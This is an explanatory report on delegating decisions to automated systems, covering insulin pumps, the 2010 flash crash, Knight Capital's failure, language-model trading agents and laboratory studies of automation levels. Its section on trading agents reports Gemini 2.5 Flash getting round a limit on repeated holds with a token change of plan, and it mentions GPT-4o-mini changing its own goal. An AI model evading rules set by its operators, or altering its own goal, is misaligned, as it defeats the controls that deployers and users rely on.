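An automated system has three parts. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose about every five minutes. An algorithm, in the pump or on a phone, compares the estimate with a set point (the glucose level it steers towards) and calculates a dose. The pump then delivers the insulin through a small tube in the skin. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery in youth* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that resets the dose every 8 to 12 minutes, or 120 to 180 times a day.

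Suppose the set point is 110 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood) and the reading is 160 and rising. The algorithm increases the insulin dose. Forty minutes later the reading is 140 and falling. Glucose is still above the set point, but the algorithm cuts the dose because the earlier insulin is still working.

Early automatic pumps could only withhold insulin when they predicted low glucose (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026, *Fully closed-loop systems*). Later ones could also add it. Most systems on sale today are hybrid closed loops, in which the patient still reports meals.

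| Decision | Who makes it in a hybrid system |
|---|---|
| Background dose, the steady supply between meals | The algorithm |
| Extra insulin when glucose is high | The algorithm in most systems, and the patient can often add more |
| Meal dose | The patient enters the grams of carbohydrate, and the device converts them with a preset ratio |
| Glucose set point | The patient or clinician, within the device's range (79 to 198 mg/dL in the system that Laesser and colleagues tested) |
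| Maximum dose | The maker, or in some systems the clinician |
| Suspension when glucose is falling | The algorithm |
| What happens when the sensor fails | The maker decides in advance, and in some systems the patient has to take over |

The algorithm therefore chooses the amount and timing of insulin and revises both all day. It never chooses the goal or the target, which is always the same patient.

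### The bionic pancreas trial

The iLet bionic pancreas takes over the meal dose as well. The user enters their body weight once and describes each meal as "usual for me", "more" or "less". The device calculates the insulin dose for the meal and delivers about three-quarters of it immediately. The user can't change that dose or request any other.

*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) followed people aged 6 to 79 for 13 weeks, with 219 assigned to the device and 107 to standard care. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over roughly three months. The usual goal is below 7%. Time in range is the share of the day that the sensor reads between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

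| Measure | Device, start | Device, during or after 13 weeks | Standard care, start | Standard care, during or after 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c | 7.9% | 7.3% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Time in range | 51% | 65% | 51% | 54% |
| Time below 54 mg/dL (median) | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

After adjustment for differences at the start, the device lowered HbA1c by half a percentage point and added 2.6 hours a day in range. People who started with the worst control gained the most. Severe hypoglycaemia was too rare to compare reliably between the groups. Ten people on the device had one episode each, and two people in standard care had three between them. The rates were 17.7 and 10.8 per 100 person-years, a difference that could easily be due to chance but would matter if it were real.

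The trial shows that a machine can set every dose without patients doing worse than they do with other methods. It does not show how much of the benefit came from taking the meal dose away from the patient, because about two-thirds of the standard-care group had no automation. When Russell and colleagues excluded everyone who had used a hybrid system before the trial, the device's advantage in HbA1c grew from 0.5 to 0.6 points, which suggests that its advantage over hybrid systems is smaller. The device group also had more unscheduled contact with trial staff (64 visits, against 12 in the standard-care group).

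Of the 107 people in standard care, 90 then used the device for 13 weeks. Their HbA1c and time below 70 mg/dL both fell, according to an abstract in *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, but one child developed ketoacidosis after the tube carrying the insulin failed.

### How much the meal report matters

In a hybrid system, a patient's meal report signals to the algorithm that glucose is about to rise and largely determines the meal dose. The bionic pancreas still uses the report as a signal but sets the dose itself. Other trials have kept the device the same and changed only what the patient reports, so they come closer to testing a single decision.

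Laesser and colleagues compared counting grams with tapping one of four meal sizes, and each participant did both. DiabetesontheNet's *Simplified meal announcement for adolescents using a hybrid closed-loop system* describes a similar comparison on another device, with three sizes and a separate group for each method. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) went further and had half of their participants stop reporting meals. The first human trial of an algorithm called MiniMed Vivera, which Bellini (2026) reviewed in *Diabetes Dialogue*, did the same.

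| Trial | Participants | Length | Time in range with the fuller report | Time in range with less or none | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laesser and colleagues: grams or rough size | 43, aged 12–20 | 3 months each way | 70.7% | 69.9% | Below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% and 1.8% of the time |
| DiabetesontheNet: grams or rough size | 34, aged 12–18 | 12 weeks | 80.3% | 73.5% | Similar |
| Wilkinson and colleagues: report or none | 73 adults | 12 weeks | 69% | 66% | No significant difference |
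| Bellini: report or none | 24 adults | 3 weeks each way | 82.3% | 73.8% | Below 54 mg/dL for 0.2–0.3% of the time in every phase |

Participants in the Laesser trial did almost as well with rough meal sizes as with carbohydrate counts, partly because their counts were inaccurate. In a picture quiz at the start, they misjudged the carbohydrate in a meal by 23 grams on average, when their typical lunch contained 55 grams. With rough sizes, the algorithm also delivered nearly three more units of background insulin a day, apparently making up for the less precise meal doses. In the other adolescent trial, rough sizes reduced time in range by more than an hour and a half per day. That trial had only about 17 people in each group and used a different algorithm, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear.

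Wilkinson and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a substantial loss of time in range when users stop reporting meals. Their best estimate is that dropping meal reports lowers time in range by 2.2 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 6.2, which is about an hour and a half a day. They had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 7 points, according to the conference abstract, *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*. The system would have failed under the 5-point limit that Laesser and colleagues used. However, HbA1c stayed the same in both groups, at 6.9% without reports and 6.8% with them.

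With Vivera, participants' glucose was in range for two fewer hours a day when they didn't report meals. When they could choose whether to report meals, they regained about a third of that time, bringing their time in range to 76.7%. Their diabetes was already well controlled, with an average HbA1c of 6.9%, so the loss might differ for other patients.

Low glucose did not become clearly more common in any of the four trials. Without warning of a meal, the algorithm has to wait for glucose to rise before it adds much insulin, so the main harm to the patient is high glucose. The algorithm dosed worse because it had less information, which is a different problem from choosing badly with the same information.

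### Who should choose the set point

The set point is the system's only goal, and people keep control of it. *Evaluating the Impact of Applying Personal Glucose Targets in a Closed-Loop System* is a retrospective analysis of several trials, in which higher set points were associated with less time in range. Older adults still spent over 80% of their time in range with set points up to 126 mg/dL, and only 1.1% of their time below 70 mg/dL with a set point of 126. Very young children had the most hypoglycaemia, even with higher set points.

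These comparisons are weak evidence of cause and effect, because people prone to dangerously low blood sugar have good reason to pick a higher set point. But they suggest that no single set point suits everyone. Patients also did not generally aim lower when given more choice. Vivera allows a set point as low as 90 mg/dL, but Bellini reports that most participants stayed at 100 and a few went higher.

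### Fully closed systems

Some researchers call a system "fully closed" if it needs no meal reports, and others only if it needs nothing from the user at all. A roadmap led by the charity Breakthrough T1D and published in October 2026 was meant to settle the definition. According to Isaacs (2026) in *Diabetes Dialogue*, a fully closed system must work without requiring reports of meals or exercise, and glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. Systems are then divided into three classes, for keeping glucose in a narrower range, 70 to 140 mg/dL, more than 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Trials must also show improvement in patients who had high distress or poor quality of life.

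The lowest class corresponds to spending about 70% of the time in the usual glucose range. By that rough conversion, Vivera without meal reports would meet the glucose requirement, and the open-source system that Wilkinson and colleagues tested would narrowly miss it.

In January 2026, Lal and colleagues wrote that no commercial system had clearance for use without meal reports. Patients who wanted such a system had to set up open-source software themselves. In October, Isaacs still described automated systems as dependent on meal and exercise reports, although some that use neural networks had reached phase 3 trials.

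Fully closed systems have also had some success in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* covers a trial in which 26 adults on dialysis used such a system for 20 days and conventional insulin therapy for another 20. Time in range was 52.8% with the system and 37.7% without it, and time below 70 mg/dL was slightly lower with the system. One person had severe hypoglycaemia during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery* describes a larger planned trial, with 244 adults over 26 weeks.

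Even these systems leave some decisions to the patient. In the trial behind *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, users did not tell the system about meals, but they could change the target glucose level and press "Boost" or "Ease Off" to temporarily raise or lower insulin delivery.

### Why delegating the dose works

None of these trials removed a safeguard to see what would happen, so the explanation for their success rests on how the devices work.

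Frequent feedback keeps mistakes small because the algorithm can start to correct a slightly wrong dose within minutes. Revision ruined LLaMA at the slot machine, but a glucose reading, unlike a past spin, is good evidence for the next decision. Revision could still do harm because insulin acts slowly. An algorithm that looked only at the current reading would keep adding insulin before the last dose had taken effect, and glucose would then crash. To avoid this, algorithms track "insulin on board", the insulin already delivered that is still active.

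A bionic pancreas user can choose a glucose target of 110, 120 or 130 mg/dL, and the device doses insulin to reach it. The algorithm can't change that target, whereas GPT-4o-mini could change its own goal in the investment game.

A limit on the dose applies even when the algorithm calculates a higher dose. In the bionic pancreas trial, the limit protected against an overdose but was too low for two children. They had long periods of high glucose while the device was already giving the most insulin its algorithm allowed, and doctors had to prescribe them a second, long-acting insulin.

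Finally, the bionic pancreas has a sensible fallback for when it loses its sensor data. It continues with a background dose based on what it delivered earlier, covers meals that the user reports, and corrects high glucose only if the user enters a reading from a blood test. Unlike a gambler, the device can't safely stop, because a patient with no insulin will eventually become very ill. In the trial, it dosed automatically 96% of the time but had sensor data only 89% of the time, so it ran on the fallback for roughly an hour and a half a day.

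### What remains hard

Meals are difficult because the insulin starts late and works slowly. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle unreported meals. The typical algorithm detected 88% of meals but took 25 to 40 minutes, and 7% of its detections were false. For someone who eats three times a day, that means an undetected meal about every three days and a false alarm about every five. A false alarm can lead to insulin for food the person never ate. Many of the studies used simulated patients, so performance in daily life may differ.

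Exercise causes the opposite problem because it can make the body more sensitive to insulin that the pump has already delivered and cannot take back. Patients can raise the set point beforehand, but Lal and colleagues point out that people forget, partly because they exercise less often than they eat. They also warn that the extra step may discourage some people from exercising.

The algorithm also depends on hardware that can fail. The bionic pancreas group had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, and the trial's medical monitor attributed nearly all of them to the tube or its needle site. The standard-care group had two, but its staff did not have to report such failures, so the numbers aren't comparable. Other faults are discovered only after a product is on sale, through adverse-event databases such as the American MAUDE. Open-source systems use the same commercial pumps and sensors,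 so a hardware recall can affect their users too.

### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

An insulin algorithm controls one quantity for one patient, and a sensor measures the result in the same units as the goal. A shop's refund agent has no sensor to measure whether a refund was fair, and the shop may discover a mistake weeks later or never. The agent can also pay the wrong customer, whereas a pump can only dose the person wearing it.

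A rule for revising the amount could work well in an insulin pump but badly in a negotiation, because a customer may hold out for a bigger refund, whereas the body doesn't raise its glucose to get more insulin.

Insulin delivery software also differs from an AI agent. Lal and colleagues note that the first systems to work without meal reports in daily life used no AI or machine learning. The systems' code specifies how each reading changes the dose, and anyone can inspect it. A language model with several tools can take actions that its deployer never considered, and a cap on refunds doesn't limit what it writes in an email. The closest match to an insulin pump would be an agent that adjusts one number and can measure the effect quickly and reliably, such as one that rents more or fewer servers as a website's traffic changes.

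## Trading algorithms: price, pace and the power to halt

A trading algorithm often responds to numbers that its own orders help to produce, such as the latest price or the volume of trading, so it may be reacting partly to its own trades. This may have happened on 6 May 2010, after an asset manager let an algorithm set the pace of a very large sale.

### The sale of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell very fast and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average was down about 9% at its lowest point. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated this "flash crash" and published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

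Their account centres on E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The asset manager wanted to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against a further fall. People chose the goal, the contract and the total amount. They left the size and timing of each order to an algorithm whose one rule was to sell contracts equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. The algorithm had no lowest acceptable price and no minimum duration, and it finished selling in about twenty minutes.

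Within the previous year, the same firm had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts of a similar programme. That time it traded partly by hand and partly with algorithms that used price and time as well as volume.

An algorithm that ties its selling pace to trading volume sells less when the market is quiet, but its own sales can also make it sell faster. Volume counts every trade, including purchases by traders who don't intend to keep what they buy. If a fast trader buys a contract from the algorithm and sells it seconds later to another fast trader, who does the same, that one sale by the algorithm can add many contracts to the volume. The algorithm then sells more in the next minute.

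Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute whatever happens. The table shows how many contracts the algorithm sells each minute, depending on how many trades each sale leads to (counting the sale itself).

| Trades per contract the algorithm sells | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the buyer keeps it) | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
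| 5 | 900 | 1,305 | 1,487 | 1,569 | 1,606 |
| 15 | 900 | 2,115 | 3,755 | 5,970 | 8,959 |

In the last row, the first 900 sales add 13,500 trades to the usual 10,000, and 9% of 23,500 is 2,115. The algorithm's pace levels off as long as each sale leads to fewer than about 11 trades (1 ÷ 0.09). Above that, each contract sold makes the algorithm sell more than one extra contract a minute later, and the pace keeps rising until the algorithm runs out of contracts. A cap of 1,000 contracts a minute would have stopped the growth and made the sale last at least 75 minutes.

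The regulators' staff found that high-frequency traders in the real market passed contracts on in a similar way. In one 14-second period, these traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Meanwhile, other buyers were disappearing. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the exchange operator CME Group, described a fall of 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts by several participants. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices rose. The exchange could halt trading without knowing whose orders were responsible.

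### How much did the order cause?

CME Group (2010) disputed the emphasis on this one seller. In the three and a half minutes before the bottom, when prices fell fastest, the asset manager made less than 5% of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME Group also defended the 9% rule, which the staff had singled out, as a safeguard that adapted the selling to the number of available buyers.

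The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. High-frequency traders inflated total sales by passing contracts among themselves, which made the asset manager's share look smaller. The manager's algorithm had also been selling for several minutes by then and may already have used up much of the demand.

Still, a share below 5% suggests that the feedback lagged when prices fell fastest. A rule based on the previous minute's volume falls behind when trading accelerates. If volume doubles every minute, 9% of the previous minute's volume is only 4.5% of the current minute's. The same rule kept selling as prices recovered, so it could not have caused a crash without a shortage of buyers.

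CME Group had an interest in clearing its own market of blame, but Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some others in the business also doubted the official account. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen pointed to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps the futures' price in line with that of a matching share fund. Without that trading, buyers in one market could not easily absorb selling in the other.

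Market manipulation is a competing explanation for the crash. In 2015, US authorities charged the trader Navinder Singh Sarao with manipulating E-mini prices that day. CME Group (2015) responded by repeating its view that the futures market had not caused the crash.

The order very likely contributed to the fall, but nobody can say how much of the fall the pace rule caused. The closest comparison is the earlier five-hour sale, which took place on a different day under different conditions.

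### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The cause of the second accident is much clearer. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US stock trading. On 1 August 2012, its software made share trades that nobody wanted for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

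The fault was in a router, a program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router has to count the shares it has traded and stop when it reaches the customer's total. In 2005 Knight moved this counter out of an old function called Power Peg, which it no longer used but left on its servers. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that flag reached the eighth server, Power Peg ran without the counter that would have stopped it.

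Customers had set the stock, the number of shares and whether to buy or sell in each of 212 small orders. The router had no working stopping rule, so those share counts no longer limited how much it traded. It made about 4 million trades in 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million shares per customer order.

Several other limits could have contained the error:

- **A link between orders sent and orders filled.** Another part of Knight's system recognised that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on to the router. Nor did Knight compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it.
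- **A cap on total exposure.** The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in under a second.
- **A procedure for halting.** Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to diagnose the problem while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg on those as well.

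Knight monitored its positions, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had a rule that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best market price, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The firm knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one that stopped some strategies if they lost too much.

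Knight lost more than $460 million and, according to the SEC (2013), paid a $12 million penalty. The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident. An exposure cap could have kept the loss small, though it would not have prevented the first bad order.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders.

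### Rules for separate parameters

The relevant US rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, to review those checks every year, and to have the chief executive certify them. The EU rules for algorithmic trading, found mainly in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, have applied since January 2018 and are similar but more specific. Both sets of rules deal with an order one parameter at a time, much as the earlier table did with a refund.

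| Parameter | US controls | EU controls |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The broker blocks securities that the customer may not trade | The firm blocks instruments that the trader has no permission to trade |
| Amount of one order | The broker sets a maximum size | The firm sets a maximum value and volume |
| Total amount | The broker sets credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for itself | The firm blocks orders that would break its own risk thresholds |
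| Price | The broker checks each order, and exchanges limit prices to a band | The firm rejects orders outside a price collar |
| Timing | The broker blocks duplicate orders and excessive orders over a short period | The firm caps the number of messages and cuts off a strategy after a set number of repeated trades |
| Stopping | Exchanges pause trading, and many offer a kill switch | The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once |

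The EU cut-off for repeated trades fits Knight's accident especially well, because a designated person has to switch the strategy back on. No row in the table covers the goal, and these rules largely leave a firm free to trade for foolish reasons if it stays within its limits.

Price bands for individual US stocks came after the flash crash. If a stock's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. The length of a pause involves a trade-off. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought CME Group's five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after important news.

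A kill switch cancels waiting orders and blocks new ones, but it doesn't undo completed trades. If Knight had pressed one after twenty minutes, it would still have had to unwind billions of dollars of unwanted positions.

### Language models with trading accounts

Since 2025, several groups have let language models trade with real or simulated money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which the company gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had 21 models divide a portfolio among several assets over 50 days. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, analysed two fleets of agents that their own laboratory runs for customers. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading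 Agents*, built a simulator with a risk gate, a layer of software that can shrink or block trades.

| Test | What the model chose | What differed between runs | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nof1 | Coin, direction, size, leverage and exit plan | The model | The prompt, the data and the model's freedom to set the size |
| *LiveTradeBench* | Each asset's share of the portfolio | The model and the market | The model's control of the shares |
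| Barton and colleagues, second fleet | Trades, leverage and exits, guided by users' settings | The settings, which users picked for themselves | The type of control each user had |
| Xue | Portfolio shares | Whether the model saw true, false or no feedback from the risk gate | The gate itself |
| Naja and colleagues | Asset, direction and exit prices | The strategy | The cap of five open positions |

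None of these tests repeats the slot-machine comparison, in which the same model played with and without control of the stake. Xue came close by switching the gate off and trying strict and loose position limits, but used a rule-based agent instead of a language model.

Alpha Arena therefore shows how models differ when they all have the same freedom, but not how much they lose by having it. Qwen 3 often took positions several times as large as those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported that four of the six models lost money between 18 October and 3 November 2025. GPT-5 did worst, losing 63% by Protos' count and 59% by the balance that ForkLog published. Nof1 acknowledged that two weeks is too short to separate skill from luck. It also influenced the size of the positions by adding leverage and encouraging fewer, larger trades,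 because fees had wiped out the models' small gains in early trials.

Leverage lets a trader hold a position worth more than the money they put up. At five times leverage, $1,000 supports a $5,000 position, and a 20% fall wipes out the $1,000. The exchange then closes the position, which traders call liquidation.

The size of a position can be a poor guide to its risk if the exit price is fixed. In one Alpha Arena trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,300 and bought about $67,000 of bitcoin at 20 times leverage. It also set a stop-loss, an instruction to sell automatically if the price fell to a certain level, which limited the likely loss to about $1,000. The models could not resize an open position, but they could close it early. Claude did not intervene over the next 443 prompts, and the position closed automatically at a profit.

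Models do not always respect a limit on timing. In a trial version of the contest, Nof1 allowed no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. After three holds, Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the rule by making a token change of plan and then holding again.

### Settings mattered more than the model

The first of Barton's two fleets ran for 21 days in early 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), an earlier paper on the same fleet, describes 3,505 agents trading their users' real money. Users could adjust settings and write instructions, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. After a 2.3% fee on every trade, 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit.

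From June 2026, the second fleet traded at live prices, mostly with simulated money. Its agents could choose their leverage for each trade but made little use of that freedom. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by recent market volatility. Volatility was nearly six times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, yet the median leverage was 5 in every group. Liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions in the calmest group to 4.3% in the most volatile. The user's risk setting and the particular agent explained far more of the variation in leverage than market conditions did.

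Timing mattered too. Trend-following agents with the highest trading-frequency setting held 11% of the positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Those with lower settings had no liquidations in 411 positions. But users chose these settings, and those who wanted the most frequent trading may also have wanted more risk in other ways.

The laboratory tried asking the agents to work out how far the price could move before liquidation. They did so in 45% of the trades they opened, but their positions stayed the same size. Fixed exits worked better, though only in a recalculation. Barton and colleagues treated the same positions as if each had closed automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, and the average result improved by 0.39 percentage points. About 60% of the improvement came from avoiding liquidations. Of these tests, this one comes closest to isolating a single delegated decision, because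 only the exit changed. Even the best of 16 exit rules did not make the fleet profitable.

Better models might not have helped much. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 of the fleet's decisions with Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen models and found no measurable difference in the quality of the choices. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the design of the system around the model affected profits more than the model did.

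Limits on each account don't stop many agents from acting at once, because each agent can stay within its own cap while doing so. In the first fleet, which used a single model throughout, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. During a sell-off in another token, there were 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them.

### Putting the limits where the orders go

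Few research systems have the kind of limits required of brokers. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of academic trading agents, found none with enforced position limits or forced exits after heavy losses. Some used a model as the risk manager, which still leaves the decision to a model.

*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for betting on future events that does have such limits, set in code outside the prompt. The code caps the size of each trade, the total amount at risk and the amount at risk on any one event. It also closes positions that lose too much and blocks new ones after a large overall loss. The cap per event is useful because an agent could otherwise place ten small bets that all depend on the same election.

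Even limits written in code can fail as Knight's did, when they exist but aren't connected. In Barton's second fleet, a technical quota left 24 of 35 new positions without automatic exits over one 48-hour period. At Naja's company, a configuration flag switched off automatic exits from 13 to 25 August 2026.

### Which rules apply to AI agents

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer sets individual parameters of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human involvement. Using a language model to pick the size of a share order fits that definition, so an investment firm that does so needs the same caps and kill function as any other algorithmic trader. The US market access rule also applies however an order is produced. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded the firms they oversee that existing duties still apply when those firms use AI.

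FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, addressed agents more directly in its 2026 oversight report. It warned that they may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. It suggested that firms restrict what an agent can do, log its actions and decide where a person should approve them, but it left the size of any limit to the firms.

Much of the testing has taken place without a broker's checks. Alpha Arena and Barton's second fleet used Hyperliquid, a decentralised cryptocurrency exchange that traders can use without a broker. There, the agent's developer has to build the limits a broker would otherwise have to provide.

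## Laboratory studies that automate one stage of a task at a time

Knight's engineers did not understand what the faulty router was doing when they stepped in, and they made the problem worse. Psychologists have studied this kind of takeover since the 1970s. In a typical experiment, a computer handles one or more stages of a task (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out), a person does the rest, and at some point the computer fails. The task stays the same throughout, so experimenters can compare how well people recover depending on which stages the computer had handled.

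### Helpful until it fails

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber split a simulated control task into four parts: monitoring displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They assigned each part to the person, the computer or both, in various combinations. Thirty people did the task, and the automation failed several times.

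In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer implemented the chosen option, but this also made it harder for them to recover after a failure. When the computer selected the option, people had less work and understood the situation better, although performance improved only slightly. Having the person and the computer generate options together was worse than having either do it alone, perhaps because people spent time comparing the computer's options with their own.

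In a refund shop, this would mean that clerks who never send a payment themselves will struggle when the software breaks, even if they still make every decision. But a study of thirty people on one simulated task is weak evidence for that, and later research found the danger at a different stage.

### Eighteen experiments together

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them wrote with another researcher. It combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The four researchers concluded that more automation helps while it works and does more harm when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

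The meta-analysis counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage or did more of the work within a stage. This rule cannot rank some pairs, such as when one system does more of the analysis and the other does more of the choosing. None of the 18 experiments compared such a pair. The two refund shops could not be ranked either, because one delegated the amount and the other the target.

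For each experiment, the researchers ranked the systems by degree of automation and again by results, treating results as tied unless they differed significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
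| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and what state it is in) | 11 | −0.29 |

All of these fit the lumberjack effect, although the result for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Tau measures only how consistently the results point in one direction, so an experiment in which automation delayed recovery by a second could have the same tau as one in which the delay was a minute.

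The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments that compared systems that only helped analyse information with systems that also helped choose the action. In these experiments, tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The researchers therefore advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

The −0.90 has weaker support than it appears to, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Advice about where to keep a person involved should not rely heavily on these two experiments.

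A single ranking can also hide the effect of automating a particular part of a task. Endsley and Kaber found that automating implementation made recovery worse, but their experiment has a tau of almost exactly zero for recovery in the meta-analysis.

### Why people recover badly

People who choose each action themselves have to keep track of what is going on. They also remember things better when they have produced them, which psychologists call the generation effect. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found a large difference in recall among 55 students who wrote programs with or without AI. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the students who had used AI could not recall any line, compared with 4% of those who had not. Someone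 who can't remember a program will probably find it harder to repair, though the recall tests did not measure that directly.

Another cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Designers have some control over how much effort a correction takes. If a clerk can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to change it, more wrong refunds will probably go out.

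People also get out of practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but they must still step in for unusual cases, which are the hardest. Laboratory experiments test this poorly because most participants are students who learned the task shortly beforehand and had little skill to lose. Their slow recoveries more likely come from lost awareness and misplaced trust.

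### The dispute over nuclear operators

One of the main objections to the meta-analysis is that most of its experiments tested students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Two of those tested military personnel on tasks that were unfamiliar or only partly related to their work. The third tested airline pilots, and the fourth tested air traffic controllers. Of the four, only the experiment with controllers measured recovery from a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

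Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews followed test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Crews with more automation were more aware of the situation, and the automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how they handled failures. These results don't match the lumberjack effect, which predicts that crews with more automation will be less aware of the situation and worse at handling failures.

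Their earlier presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), covers this experiment and three others:

- In 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers found 17 probable cases of crews losing touch with the process. After examining these with experts, they concluded that the loss of performance they had expected was absent.
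- For a 1998 experiment, they tried to calculate the level of automation in six realistic scenarios from records of what the automatic devices and the operators did. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any level for any scenario.
- In a 2002 experiment, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or handling failures. Most of the participants were engineers who worked alone, and they did not have to use the automated system.

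Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the study of licensed crews. The most serious is that the automation never failed. When something went wrong, a valve in the plant did not close, but the software guiding the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns a failure of the automation itself, and working automation may well help people deal with a broken valve.

The study also couldn't show whether there was a trade-off, because it didn't measure routine performance. The awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important in a given situation, not whether they knew the current readings, so they could do well from general knowledge of the plant. Operators did report more difficulty keeping track of the process when more of it was automated, which fits the lumberjack effect. With eight crews in each condition, the study may have been too small to detect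 a difference.

Jamieson and Skraaning had already argued that other experiments in the same laboratory used similar methods and found the expected effects, and that the awareness test did respond to differences between scenarios. This partly answers the points about sample size and awareness, but not the one about the valve.

The nuclear study therefore doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but the objections to the study don't supply the missing evidence from skilled people doing complex work. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open. By 2024, the two sides were arguing about what should count as an automation failure.

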